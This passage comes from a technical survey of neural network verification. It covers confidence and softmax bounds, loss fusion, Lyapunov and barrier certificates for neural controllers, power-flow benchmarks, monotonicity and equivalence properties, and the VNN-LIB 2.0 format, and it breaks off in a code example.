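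Ignoring these dependencies can still help verification inside a transformer. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trained small attention models to tell the digit 0 from 1. With changes of 0.03 per pixel and images cut into 16 patches, CROWN verified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and their method verified 77.8%. An attention layer passes the probabilities on to later layers, so CROWN must relax the complete softmax rather than stopping at the sum. For larger blocks, they compute both CROWN's bound and their own and keep the better one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this raised the verified share from 5.6% to 14.0% with changes of 0.02.

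*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) keeps the dependencies and uses a solver that needs more computation. Its lower bound on the exponential is exact and its upper bound is a chord, so it has the same asymmetry as a confidence threshold. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, an early language model, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The attention problem is NP-hard because computing the scores requires multiplying two varying quantities, and Ataei proves that the softmax is not the cause. A confidence layer at the end of a classifier does not add such a multiplication. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

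### Loss fusion

The most widely used form of this encoding comes from training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log p_y. In terms of the margins it is log S, where

S = 1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y) = 1/p_y.

Requiring a confidence of at least τ is therefore the same as requiring the loss to stay at or below −log τ.

In loss fusion, Xu and colleagues append S to the network as its only output and bound it in one backward pass, so the computation in that pass no longer grows in proportion to the number of classes. The logarithm is increasing, so the verifier can apply it to the finished bound without relaxing it.

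They also prove that the fused bound is never looser than the loss computed from lower bounds on the margins, provided that both use the same ranges for the margins. As in the example, this is because a chord never rises above the exponential's highest value on the range. The fused bound on the loss in that example is 0.318, while the separate margins give 0.551.

On CIFAR-10, fusion cut ResNeXt's time per pass through the data from 133 to 56 seconds and its memory use from 43.7 to 18.6 gigabytes. On Tiny ImageNet, all four networks had previously run out of memory. With fusion they fitted, and training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Xu and colleagues could also train on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. With changes of 1/255 per pixel, the verified error rate was 91.3%, compared with 93.9% for the earlier interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues.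 The networks were still far from reliable, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of fusion, since the new method also used tighter bounds than intervals.

A bound on the loss cannot replace the margins in ordinary robustness checks, which only require class y to have the highest score. A confidence above 50% guarantees this, but with 200 classes y can have the highest score with a confidence just above 0.5%. The fused layer therefore encodes a stronger condition than necessary, and branching cannot use it to prove robustness on inputs where y has the highest score but low confidence.

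### Confidence as a condition

The properties so far require the verifier to prove something about the confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead use confidence to decide which inputs a property covers. They wanted to verify robustness for all possible inputs, not just those near one image. But any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary where a tiny change alters the answer, so no useful network is robust everywhere. Their property therefore applies only when the network's confidence on an input exceeds a threshold κ. Any sufficiently similar input must then receive the same class. A fairness version compares otherwise similar people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender.

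Checking this involves two merged copies of the network and a softmax. Athavale and colleagues used Marabou, a complete solver for networks built from linear pieces, which cannot handle exponentials. They therefore replaced the sum over competitors with its largest term. The logarithm of a sum of n − 1 exponentials lies between the largest exponent and that exponent plus log(n − 1), so for n classes

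sig(m − log(n − 1)) ≤ p_y ≤ sig(m),

where m is the smallest margin of y and sig(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). They then approximated this S-shaped function with 35 straight segments. The main text prints a plus sign before log(n − 1), but the proof in the appendix requires a minus.

This is another form of the linear bracket from the beginning of the section. The two sides coincide for two classes, but can differ by 0.17 for three and by 0.5 for ten. Branching cannot reduce this difference, because the difference comes from approximating the property, not from the relaxation. At x = 1 in the three-class example, the lower side gives 0.576 even though the solver has the exact scores. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

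To keep proofs valid, the method uses the lower estimate and reduces the threshold by the largest possible error. A three-class network therefore gets a certificate for κ = 0.999 only if the property holds wherever the estimate exceeds about 0.828, which includes inputs with margins as small as 2.3. The upper estimate would have been a better choice. A confidence above 0.999 implies that every margin exceeds 6.9, so a verifier can use these linear conditions instead of computing an exponential or a sigmoid. The proof then covers all the required inputs and only a few others.

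The experiments used networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. Three of the four networks had only two classes, so a confidence threshold for them is a single linear row. Athavale and colleagues proved that the credit-risk network was robust for confidences above 0.75, and the other three for confidences above 0.5. They also proved that the credit-risk network was fair with respect to gender and age for confidences above 0.5, which took about 10 seconds per attribute.

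The fourth network, trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had three classes. The solver found fairness violations for ethnicity at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and took almost three hours to report a proof at 0.999. That proof is doubtful. One counterexample had a true confidence of 0.969. The lower estimate for that confidence must be at least 0.93, so a check of everything above 0.828 should have found the counterexample. The code may have used the printed plus sign, which makes the estimate too high. That error alone would keep proofs valid, since more inputs would count as confident, but the approximated sigmoid can also be off by 0.005, which is five times the distance from 0.999 to 1.

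Athavale and colleagues point out that a network with low confidence everywhere satisfies such a property trivially. Dividing all the scores by a large constant makes confidence low everywhere without changing any answers, so a certificate is of little use unless the network is often confident.

### Whether an exact answer always exists

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a complete verifier can always finish in principle. Exponentials remove this guarantee. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers networks that contain ReLUs, sigmoids, hyperbolic tangents and a logarithmic version of the ReLU, log(ReLU(x) + 1). It proves that some algorithm can always correctly decide properties of such networks if and only if some algorithm can do the same for all statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication,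 comparison and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists, and the question was still open when the paper appeared.

One direction of the proof rewrites each activation as an equation with exponentials, so v = sig(t) becomes (exp(t) + 1)v = exp(t). A softmax threshold has a similar form, so a positive answer to Tarski's problem would cover it too. The other direction builds logarithms out of the activation functions and multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms. This direction needs the logarithmic ReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues hoped to remove that requirement.

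Despite the theorem, high confidence is decidable for an ordinary classifier if the network contains only ReLUs, the exponentials appear only in the added layer, and the weights, input box and τ are all rational. On each linear piece of the network, the sum of exponentials is convex, so it is largest at a corner, where all the scores are rational. An algorithm can check every corner by computing the sum to more and more digits until it is clearly above or below the limit. This could go on forever only if the sum equalled the limit, which the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem rules out unless all the scores are tied, and the algorithm can check for ties separately. However, the number of corners makes this procedure impractical.

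Allowing a small error also restores decidability. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that computing a network's output range to within a given tolerance is NP-complete for ReLUs, sigmoids and similar functions. To connect this result with richer properties, they compile each formula into a single added output, as Bunel and colleagues did. The number of extra neurons is proportional to the formula's length. They note that the construction extends to formulas containing activation functions.

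Unlike the minimum layer described earlier, their "and" computes −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) for two numbers a and b. The result is zero if both are non-negative and negative otherwise. If a verifier can show that both clauses always hold, both ReLUs output zero and the bound is exactly zero, whereas relaxing a minimum layer could give a negative bound. But the output is never positive, so a tool that accepts only strictly positive bounds could never prove a requirement in this form. Isac and colleagues avoid this problem because their formula describes the violation, so a proof has to show that the output is always negative.

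To express "not", the encoding adds an input e, greater than 0 and at most 1, and replaces "a is negative" with "−e − a ≥ 0 for some e". This is exact, but a verifier's input box normally includes its end points. If the box includes e = 0, the verifier wrongly counts a = 0 as a violation. If the box starts at a small positive number instead, the verifier misses violations smaller than that number.

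## Control certificates and physical constraints inside the network

The properties so far have concerned only the network's outputs. When a network flies a drone or sets the voltages in a power grid, engineers also need to know how those outputs affect the physical system. To encode such a property, the added layers have to compute the physics. They can include sines, products and other networks, so the network under test may be only a small part of the graph that the verifier bounds.

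### Turning stability into an "or"

A neural controller reads a machine's state x, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds, and returns a control u = π(x). The dynamics f give the state one time step later, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Engineers want to prove that the machine always settles at a target state, but nobody can check infinitely many steps one by one. A Lyapunov function V reduces the problem to a single step. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If every step satisfies

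V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1, V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target. With κ = 0.1, only about half a percent of V remains after 50 steps. V is often a network too. Its designers can build it to be positive by construction, which leaves only the decrease to verify.

V seldom decreases from every state. Motors have limited force, so a drone that has tilted too far may fall no matter what the controller does. Engineers therefore look for a set of states that the machine never leaves once inside, usually the part of a box B where V(x) < ρ. If x is in this set, V must decrease and the next state must still lie in B.

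α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, and the set V(x) < ρ generally has curved edges. Li and colleagues solve this by rewriting the "if–then" as an "or" that must hold on the whole box:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

The approach builds on *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* by Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024). To see why it works, suppose x is in B and V(x) < ρ. The first clause is false, so the second must be true. The next state g(x) is then also in B with V(g(x)) < ρ, so it stays in the set, and the same argument applies to every later step. g(x) must stay in B because V may also be below ρ outside the box, where nobody has checked the decrease. Li and colleagues warn that the simpler plan of proving the decrease on the whole box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

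The "or" is equivalent to the "if–then", which is only a sufficient condition for stability. A counterexample refutes this V with these values of κ and ρ, but the controller may still be stable, and another V might prove it.

### The computation graph

Written out in full, the compiled property uses one copy of the controller, one of the dynamics and two of V.

| Part of the graph | Takes | Computes |
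|---|---|---|
| Controller π | x | u |
| Dynamics f | x and u | the next state x′ |
| V, first copy | x | V(x) |
| V, second copy | x′ | V(x′) |
| Linear layer | V(x), V(x′), x′ | V(x) − ρ, the decrease (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x′), and the distance from x′ to each side of B |
| Minimum | the decrease and the distances | the "and" |
| Maximum | V(x) − ρ and the minimum | the final output |

A box in n dimensions has 2n sides, so the minimum takes 2n + 1 numbers, or 13 for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. As the section on and/or conditions explained, a minimum layer can lose a lot of precision, and the formula can be rearranged to avoid that layer. Here the rearranged formula has 13 rows, one for each condition, and each row requires either V(x) ≥ ρ or that row's condition.

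Li and colleagues use this arrangement, and the procedure they describe doesn't need the maximum layer either. α,β-CROWN bounds the clauses of an "or" separately and accepts a box as soon as one bound is positive. That amounts to putting all the weight on a single clause, so the verifier relies on splitting the state box. A common rule is to split the state variable with the largest product of its range and its coefficient in the linear bound.

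The one-dimensional system x′ = 1.5x + u, where x′ is the next state, illustrates the drawback. With u = 0, the state moves away from zero. The controller applies u = −x, limited to [−0.5, 0.5]. When |x| ≤ 0.5, the next state is 0.5x. When x > 0.5, it is 1.5x − 0.5, which is closer to zero than x only if x < 1. Let V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and B = [−1.5, 1.5].

For x between 0.5 and 1.5, all the functions are linear, so the verifier needs no relaxation. The decrease is 0.5 − 0.6x, and the other clause is x − 0.8.

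| Method, for x in [0.5, 1.5] | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Decrease only | −0.4 |
| V(x) − ρ only | −0.3 |
| Best weighted average of the two | 0.0125 |
| True minimum of the larger one | 0.0125 |

A maximum layer with well-chosen slopes proves this row at once. If the verifier bounds the clauses separately, it can accept only boxes that lie entirely above 0.8 or entirely below 0.833, so it may need boxes as narrow as 0.033 near the edge of the set. In one dimension this takes a few splits. With six state variables, the edge is a five-dimensional surface, and covering it with boxes a hundredth as wide as the region takes about 100⁵ (ten billion) boxes. Users could add a maximum layer themselves, which might avoid many of these splits but would help less where V is strongly curved.

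The target state, x = 0, causes a different problem. V(x) and V(x′) are both zero there, so the decrease is zero and no verifier can prove that it is positive. Verification also fails on boxes around the target, because if x lies between −w and w, with w below 0.5, the best linear bound on the decrease is −0.5w, which is negative however small w is. The tolerance of 0.000001 in Li and colleagues' example code, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem but changes the guarantee. If each step can add that much to V, then with κ = 0.1 the machine is guaranteed to reach only the region where V is about 0.00001, not the target itself.

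### Derivatives and choices

Many physical models run in continuous time, so V must decrease at every instant. Its gradient multiplied by the machine's velocity must therefore be negative enough. auto_LiRPA can add nodes to the graph that compute this gradient by the chain rule, and then bound them like any other nodes. Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target by adding a third clause, V(x) < c₁, to the "or". The condition that the next state stays in the box becomes the condition that the machine is not moving outwards at any face of the box.

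The method also applies to control barrier functions. Such a function h is non-negative on a set of safe states and certifies that in each of them *some* permitted control keeps the machine safe. This condition has the form "for every state there exists a control", but a verifier handles only "for every". In many machines the control enters the dynamics linearly, so the best control is always at a corner of the permitted range. Li and colleagues therefore replace "there exists" with a maximum over the corners. If m controls each have their own limits, there are 2ᵐ corners, but a sum of m absolute values gives the same maximum with far fewer operations.

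Besides rewriting "and" and "or", the added layers in this case remove a quantifier that no combination of conditions on a fixed controller's outputs could express. But the resulting graph contains gradients and products, all of which the verifier must relax.

### Controllers in the 2026 competition

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition, both described by Ladner and colleagues, contain certificates of this kind. LSNC-ReLU tests the stability of the drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 instances covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Cersyve covers common control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks include the dynamics, the controller and a learned safety certificate. The verifier must show that the certified states obey the safety constraints and that the system never leaves those states.

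| Tool | LSNC-ReLU: proved | LSNC-ReLU: counterexamples | Cersyve: proved | Cersyve: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved everything, while no other tool proved a single LSNC-ReLU property. The size of the networks can't explain this. The whole LSNC-ReLU model has 275 parameters, whereas PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million. Nor can sines, because the benchmark's dynamics are a small ReLU network. The difficulty more likely comes from the input region. An image classifier's property usually covers tiny changes to one picture, but a stability certificate covers a large range of physical states.

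Two facts limit what the 68 proofs show. First, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained its controller and V with a method that uses bounds from branch and bound. Li and colleagues say that such training produced a drone model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Vibecheck's equal score suggests that the benchmark suits more than one tool, but controllers trained in other ways may be much harder to verify. Second, the proofs hold for the ReLU network that imitates the drone and don't cover a real drone that behaves differently. Engineers could add the difference as an extra input with its own range, as Li and colleagues do for disturbances such as wind, but this adds dimensions to an input box that is already hard to split.

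### Cutting away states that need no proof

In the one-dimensional example, no violation is possible where V(x) ≥ 0.8. If the verifier removes those states from [0.5, 1.5], only [0.5, 0.8] remains. On that interval, the decrease is at least 0.02 and x′ is at most 0.7. These bounds prove both parts of the property without splitting or a maximum layer.

Clip-and-Verify, which the section on and/or conditions introduced, does this for whole networks. Zhou and colleagues offer two versions and illustrate them with a small example. Let x₁ range from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1, and suppose that only inputs with x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0 still need checking. Relaxed clipping finds the smallest box around those inputs, with x₁ at most 1 and x₂ at least 5/7. On this box, a neuron that computes 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 has an upper bound of −2.71, compared with 5 on the original box, so its ReLU always outputs zero. Complete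 clipping bounds the neuron on the cut region itself and gets −3, the exact maximum. Relaxed clipping needs one calculation for all neurons, while complete clipping needs one for each neuron whose bound it tightens.

Zhou and colleagues tested both on lsnc, an older version of the drone benchmark whose dynamics were not limited to ReLUs.

| Method on lsnc | Subproblems | Time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
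| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 40 |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 40 |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 million | 98 s | 40 |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 40 |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the total time by only 27%, so each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. It proved no additional properties. The extra work still saved time on these small networks, and in a separate test the time kept falling as the method tightened a larger share of the neurons. But on an image classifier, tightening every neuron roughly doubled the average time.

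Clipping matters more on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on two larger drone tasks with a three-day limit for each, and it finished neither without clipping. It finished the first in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, using 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, using 1.1 billion. The second task has a larger region of attraction. It also timed out with relaxed clipping, but took 29 hours with complete clipping.

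These tasks are narrower than full stability proofs. The verifier checked only states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001 for the first task and between 2.0 and 2.1 for the second. By Li and colleagues' continuous-time theorem, a proof on such a ring, together with the check on the faces of the box, shows that the drone can't leave the set inside the ring. It doesn't show that the drone reaches the target, which would also require proofs for lower values of V. A thin ring in six dimensions is close to the five-dimensional surface described earlier, so it isn't surprising that even the best method needed over a billion subproblems.

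### Power flow as a set of layers

The operator of an electricity grid must repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce and at what voltages. This optimisation problem is called AC optimal power flow. A neural network can predict a solution from the demand at each point in the grid, but the prediction is not guaranteed to be physically possible. In ml4acopf, a benchmark from the 2026 competition, the verifier must show that the prediction comes close enough to being physically possible for every small change in demand.

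The benchmark checks four kinds of constraint. Each generator's output and each voltage must stay within limits, the power arriving at each point must equal the power leaving it, and no line may carry more than it can bear. The first two are limits on quantities that the network predicts. The other two need the equations of alternating current. In a standard model, the power entering a line at one end is

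p = g·v₁² − v₁v₂(g cos θ + b sin θ),

where v₁ and v₂ are the voltages at its two ends, θ is the difference between their phase angles, and g and b are constants of the line.

VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's older format, could not express sines or cosines. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers therefore attached a second component to the prediction network that computes how far each constraint is violated. The specification then only has to compare the result with a threshold. VNN-LIB 2.0 supports nonlinear operations, but a bound-based verifier still has to relax them, whether they appear in the network or in the specification.

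Power balance is an equality, so in practice it needs a tolerance, which the threshold provides. The benchmark's designers adjusted the tolerance and the size of the changes in demand by checking whether a simple gradient attack could easily find a counterexample. They acknowledge that the changes don't exactly match physical laws. A proof therefore gives a sound bound on the violation, but a grid operator would have to decide whether that bound is good enough.

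### Relaxing sines and products

Chords and tangents bound a sine much as they bound an exponential. Between 0 and π, the curve bends downwards, so the chord is the lower line and any tangent is a valid upper one. Between −π and 0, the roles are reversed. If the range spans zero, Li and colleagues use tangents for both lines.

For a product xy, the lower bounds come from multiplying two numbers that can't be negative. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

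xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The upper ends of the ranges give a second lower bound, and pairing the lower end of one range with the upper end of the other gives two upper bounds. Each bound is exact along two adjacent sides of the rectangle of possible values. Its error is largest at the corner opposite the one where those sides meet, where it equals the product of the two ranges' widths. For voltages between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest error is 0.04, and halving both ranges reduces it to 0.01.

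The bounds also depend on how the designers write each operation. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. If the graph computes x·x as a product of two inputs, the best linear lower bound is −1, because the relaxation treats the inputs as independent. If the graph uses a square operation instead, a tangent gives the true minimum of 0. α,β-CROWN supports both operations, so two graphs that compute the same physics can give different bounds.

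The equations also use the sine and cosine of the same angle, and relaxing them separately loses the connection between them. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ is always 1, but for θ between 0 and 1, interval bounds allow it to be as high as 1.708. The best linear bounds, with tangents for the sine and cosine and chords for the squares, give 1.215. Splitting the range of θ into halves lowers this to 1.060, and into quarters to 1.015. Each halving cuts the error to a little over a quarter of its previous size.

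### Branching on operations without an "on" and "off"

A verifier could narrow the range of θ by splitting the network's input ranges, but the ml4acopf networks have between 22 and 402 inputs. With 402 inputs, halving each range once would produce 2⁴⁰² boxes. Splitting the range of θ directly takes much less computation, even though θ is an intermediate value in the graph.

β-CROWN does this for ReLUs, where the split is always at zero. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extends it to other operations. It chooses a point s and creates one case with θ ≤ s and another with θ ≥ s. In each case the verifier uses tighter lines for the operation, and it adds the condition on θ to the bound as β-CROWN does. A sine, like an exponential, stays curved after a split, so the verifier may have to split the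 same angle many times, and the choice of s affects how quickly the error shrinks.

The competition's vision transformer benchmark gives some idea of what such branching can achieve, because its networks contain softmax and other non-ReLU operations. Its designers removed images that a plain CROWN-style bound could easily verify. On the remaining 200, α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties and SuperSimple proved none. In a separate test on vision transformers, Zhou and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN verified 59% of the images without clipping, averaging 150 subproblems per verified image. With clipping, it verified 61% in half the time, averaging 85 subproblems. So the linear constraints that help with stability rings also help when a verifier splits on internal values.

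### Comparing results with and without branching

SuperSimple never branches, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN might show how much the added layers depend on branching. The table counts only proofs, because a counterexample doesn't require bounds.

| Benchmark | Added layers | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Comparisons between scores | 54 | 139 | 39% |
| ml4acopf | Power-flow equations | 17 | 62 | 27% |
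| Cersyve | Dynamics and safety certificate | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| LSNC-ReLU | Dynamics and Lyapunov function | 0 | 68 | 0% |

Other benchmarks contradict the idea that SuperSimple proves less when properties contain more physics. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and its properties compare the network's output with a linear function of its input. The format could not relate inputs to outputs in this way, so the designers copied the inputs to the end of the network and added a linear layer. Neither step needs a relaxation, but SuperSimple proved only 14 of the 59 properties that α,β-CROWN proved (24%), a slightly lower share than on the power grid, which involves sines and products.

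Results vary even more on ordinary classification. On a malware detector, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On Tiny ImageNet, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 139, although both benchmarks use plain margins. The Tiny ImageNet benchmark excluded images that CROWN could already verify, so a tool without branching was almost certain to fail.

ACAS Xu isn't a clean experimental control. Most of its properties contain an "or". The exception caps a single score, which takes one linear row to encode. The first 45 instances appear to check this property on each of the 45 networks. SuperSimple proved none of them, while α,β-CROWN proved them in about two seconds each. SuperSimple's 54 proofs therefore come mostly from properties with an "or". The cap applies to a much larger set of inputs, which probably matters more than the extra logic.

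The tools also differ in their methods. Besides running on a GPU, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes (additional constraints that tighten a relaxation) and uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks. Some of its extra proofs may come from these methods rather than from branching on bounds.

A fairer test would run α,β-CROWN on the same problems with and without branching, which a single setting can turn off. The power-grid benchmark would suit this test because its four kinds of constraint share the same prediction networks. Generator and voltage limits apply to predicted quantities, while power balance and line limits depend on the sines and products. If branching mattered far more for power balance and line limits, the added physics would be the likely reason. The published totals combine all four kinds, so they don't show whether branching matters more for some kinds than others.

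## Properties that compare several runs or networks

A Lyapunov certificate already puts two copies of V into one graph, but the first state and the controller determine the second state. Other properties compare runs whose inputs can vary separately. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains one of these, monotonicity, with the example of a website that predicts house prices, which should never quote less for a house because its floor area is larger. Only a pair of prices can break this rule, so the verifier has to consider two runs of the network at once.

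Three properties of this kind are common.

| Property | Inputs | Condition on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x′ ≥ x | f(x′) ≥ f(x) |
| Global robustness | x′ within δ of x | f(x′) within ε of f(x) |
| Equivalence | the same x for both networks | g(x) within ε of f(x) |

### Two copies and a subtraction

To check global robustness, Katz and colleagues used two copies of a network, each with its own input. A bound-based verifier can treat the pair as one larger network whose inputs are x and a change d. The first layer computes x′ = x + d, and the last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's. Using d as an input keeps the input region a box. For global robustness, each coordinate of d lies between −δ and δ. For monotonicity in floor area, the floor-area coordinate of d ranges upward from 0 and the others are fixed at 0.

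If x can be at most 1, x + d may exceed that limit. The merged model can cap it with min(x + d, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − d). Capping still covers every permitted pair and adds one ReLU per coordinate.

Monotonicity has a further complication at d = 0, where the two runs are identical and their difference is exactly zero. As with the Lyapunov condition at the target, engineers have to either allow a small tolerance or require d to exceed some minimum.

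For equivalence, networks f and g receive the same input x, and the last layer computes the difference between their scores. Checking that both predict the same class requires more conditions. For every ordered pair of different classes j and k, either some class other than j must score at least as high as j in f, or j must score at least as high as k in g. With five classes, this gives 20 rows, each an "or" of five inequalities.

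Albarghouthi notes that two networks, f and g, are very unlikely to agree on every possible image, since most are meaningless noise, and suggests a weaker property. For any two slightly brighter or darker variants of an image from a fixed set, f must assign the first variant the same class that g assigns the second. This also tests robustness, because if f and g are the same network, the property fails whenever that network classifies two variants differently. A network may therefore not count as equivalent to itself. Giving both networks the same variant avoids this problem.

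Katz and colleagues explain that global robustness is harder to prove than robustness near one image because the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs, which raises the theoretical number of cases from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. In 2017, Reluplex could prove global robustness only on small networks.

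A property that compares two runs can sometimes be checked with a single run. For example, one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, includes monotonicity properties around a given point. The network's output at that point is already known, so the verifier only has to compare the output of one run with a constant.

The NN4Sys benchmark compares two varying inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, its networks predict where a record is stored in a database, estimate how many rows a query will return, or choose the quality of a video stream. A query with looser conditions can't return fewer rows, so the estimate should not fall when the conditions are loosened, a property called monotonicity. The competition's older format allowed only one network with one input, so the designers had to merge both runs into one model. α,β-CROWN proved all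 194 properties, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and SuperSimple 26. The benchmark also includes properties that limit prediction errors, and the published totals don't separate these from the monotonicity properties.

### What the subtraction preserves

The network from the first section,

f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x) + 0.25,

shows how much a verifier can lose when it compares two runs. Let x range over [−1, 1] and d over [−0.1, 0.1], and suppose that the output must never change by more than 0.5. The slope of f is never above 2, so the true change is at most 0.2.

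The exact range of f is [0.25, 1.25]. A verifier that uses this range for each copy, but not the relation between the copies, gets a lower bound on f(x′) − f(x) of 0.25 − 1.25 = −1, which does not prove the property. In practice the bounds on each copy are not exact either, and CROWN gives −2.1 instead of −1.

With the copies merged, the backward pass can trace both outputs to the same x, so the terms in x can cancel. But CROWN still relaxes four ReLUs and combines the worst-case error of each, although matching neurons in the two copies almost always behave alike. Even with the best slopes, the bound is only −1.7.

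A relational method tracks the difference between matching neurons. If a ReLU's input rises or falls by t, its output changes in the same direction by between 0 and t. In the example, the inputs of each matching pair differ by 2d, which is at most 0.2 in size. Each pair of ReLU outputs therefore differs by at most 0.2, and the final outputs by at most 0.4. This proves the property in one pass. ReluDiff, a 2020 method that tracks such differences, was designed to compare two networks with the same structure.

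| Method | Lower bound on f(x′) − f(x) |
|---|---|
| CROWN, copies bounded separately | −2.1 |
| CROWN, merged copies | −1.7 |
| Exact range of each copy | −1 |
| Differences between matching neurons | −0.4 |
| The same, with d split at 0 | −0.2 |
| True minimum | −0.2 |

Branching can also prove the property without tracking differences. If the verifier cuts the range of x into 14 equal parts and bounds each copy exactly on every part, it can prove that the outputs differ by less than 0.5. As before, this becomes impractical with many inputs.

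A verifier that doesn't use the link between the copies may split on more neurons than necessary. Once 2x + 1 is at least 0.2 in the first copy, 2x′ + 1 cannot be negative in the second, so the matching ReLU is on too and doesn't need a split.

Tracking differences also has limits. It can't prove that f never decreases, even though this is true. When d is positive, each ReLU's output rises by at least 0 and at most 2d, and f subtracts the second output, so the lower bound on the change in f is −2d. If no weight were negative, the same method would prove monotonicity.

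Another approach replaces the second run with a derivative, since a network whose slope is never negative is monotone. Splitting x at −0.5 and 0 gives three cases with slopes of 0, 2 and 0, which proves that f is monotone using a single copy of the network. The added layers must then compute the derivative, as they do for some of the control certificates in the previous section.

### Properties that mention the input

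Some properties need only one run but compare its output with its input. Albarghouthi describes an example from Qin and colleagues in which a network predicts a pendulum's next state, and the pendulum's energy must not increase. An ordinary specification matrix cannot express this property because it multiplies only the network's outputs, and the energy before the step depends on the input.

The solution is a skip connection, which carries the input unchanged to the end of the network, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark from the previous section. Its taxiing controller works from camera images, so the designers put an image generator in front of it. The combined network has four inputs, which are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. In each region of the input space, a linear model Ax + b approximates the steering command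 y, and the property is

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U,

where L and U are the permitted errors. After the skip connection, one linear layer computes y − Ax, and the rest is an ordinary pair of limits.

As with classification margins, subtracting inside the graph gives tighter bounds than bounding y and Ax separately, because their shared terms can cancel.

In 2026, eight verifiers proved all 59 true properties and found a counterexample to the one false property. SobolBox gave the same answers, but they are not proofs because it relies on sampling. The tools had an average of 15 minutes per property. The networks have only four inputs, so splitting the input box is practical.

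### The case against merging

NN4Sys and LinearizeNN use merged models because the competition stated its properties in VNN-LIB 1.0, a format that assumes one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. It names each input value X and each output value Y, followed by a number. The usual reference for the format is *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023). The network is in a separate file, usually in ONNX, the standard format for exchanging trained networks.

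In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to merging networks before verification for two reasons. The first is that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. If x and x′ range over the same box, every hidden neuron has the same range in both copies, so the solver needs to compute it only once. Computing these ranges often takes most of the solver's time. Roy and colleagues expect sharing to improve efficiency drastically but report no experiments.

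A solver could still work out which neurons match by searching a merged file for repeated weights. But this is laborious and can easily fail, because a program that simplifies the merged graph may rearrange one copy and not the other. The difference-tracking method above also needs to know which neurons match, so it has the same problem.

They also object that the merged model is not the one that runs in the deployed system. A proof about the merged model is only as reliable as the script that built it. If that script copies the wrong weights or reverses the subtraction, the verifier may give a correct answer about the wrong function.

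The verified network can differ from the original system by more than an added subtraction, as in NN4Sys. The original database index uses a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this choice between networks, so NN4Sys trains one larger network to replace the whole tree. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original index.

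### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Matthew Daggitt, one of the standard's developers, announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. Apart from a line that gives the version, the robustness property from the example looks like this:

```
(declare-network before
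  (declare-input X real [1,1])
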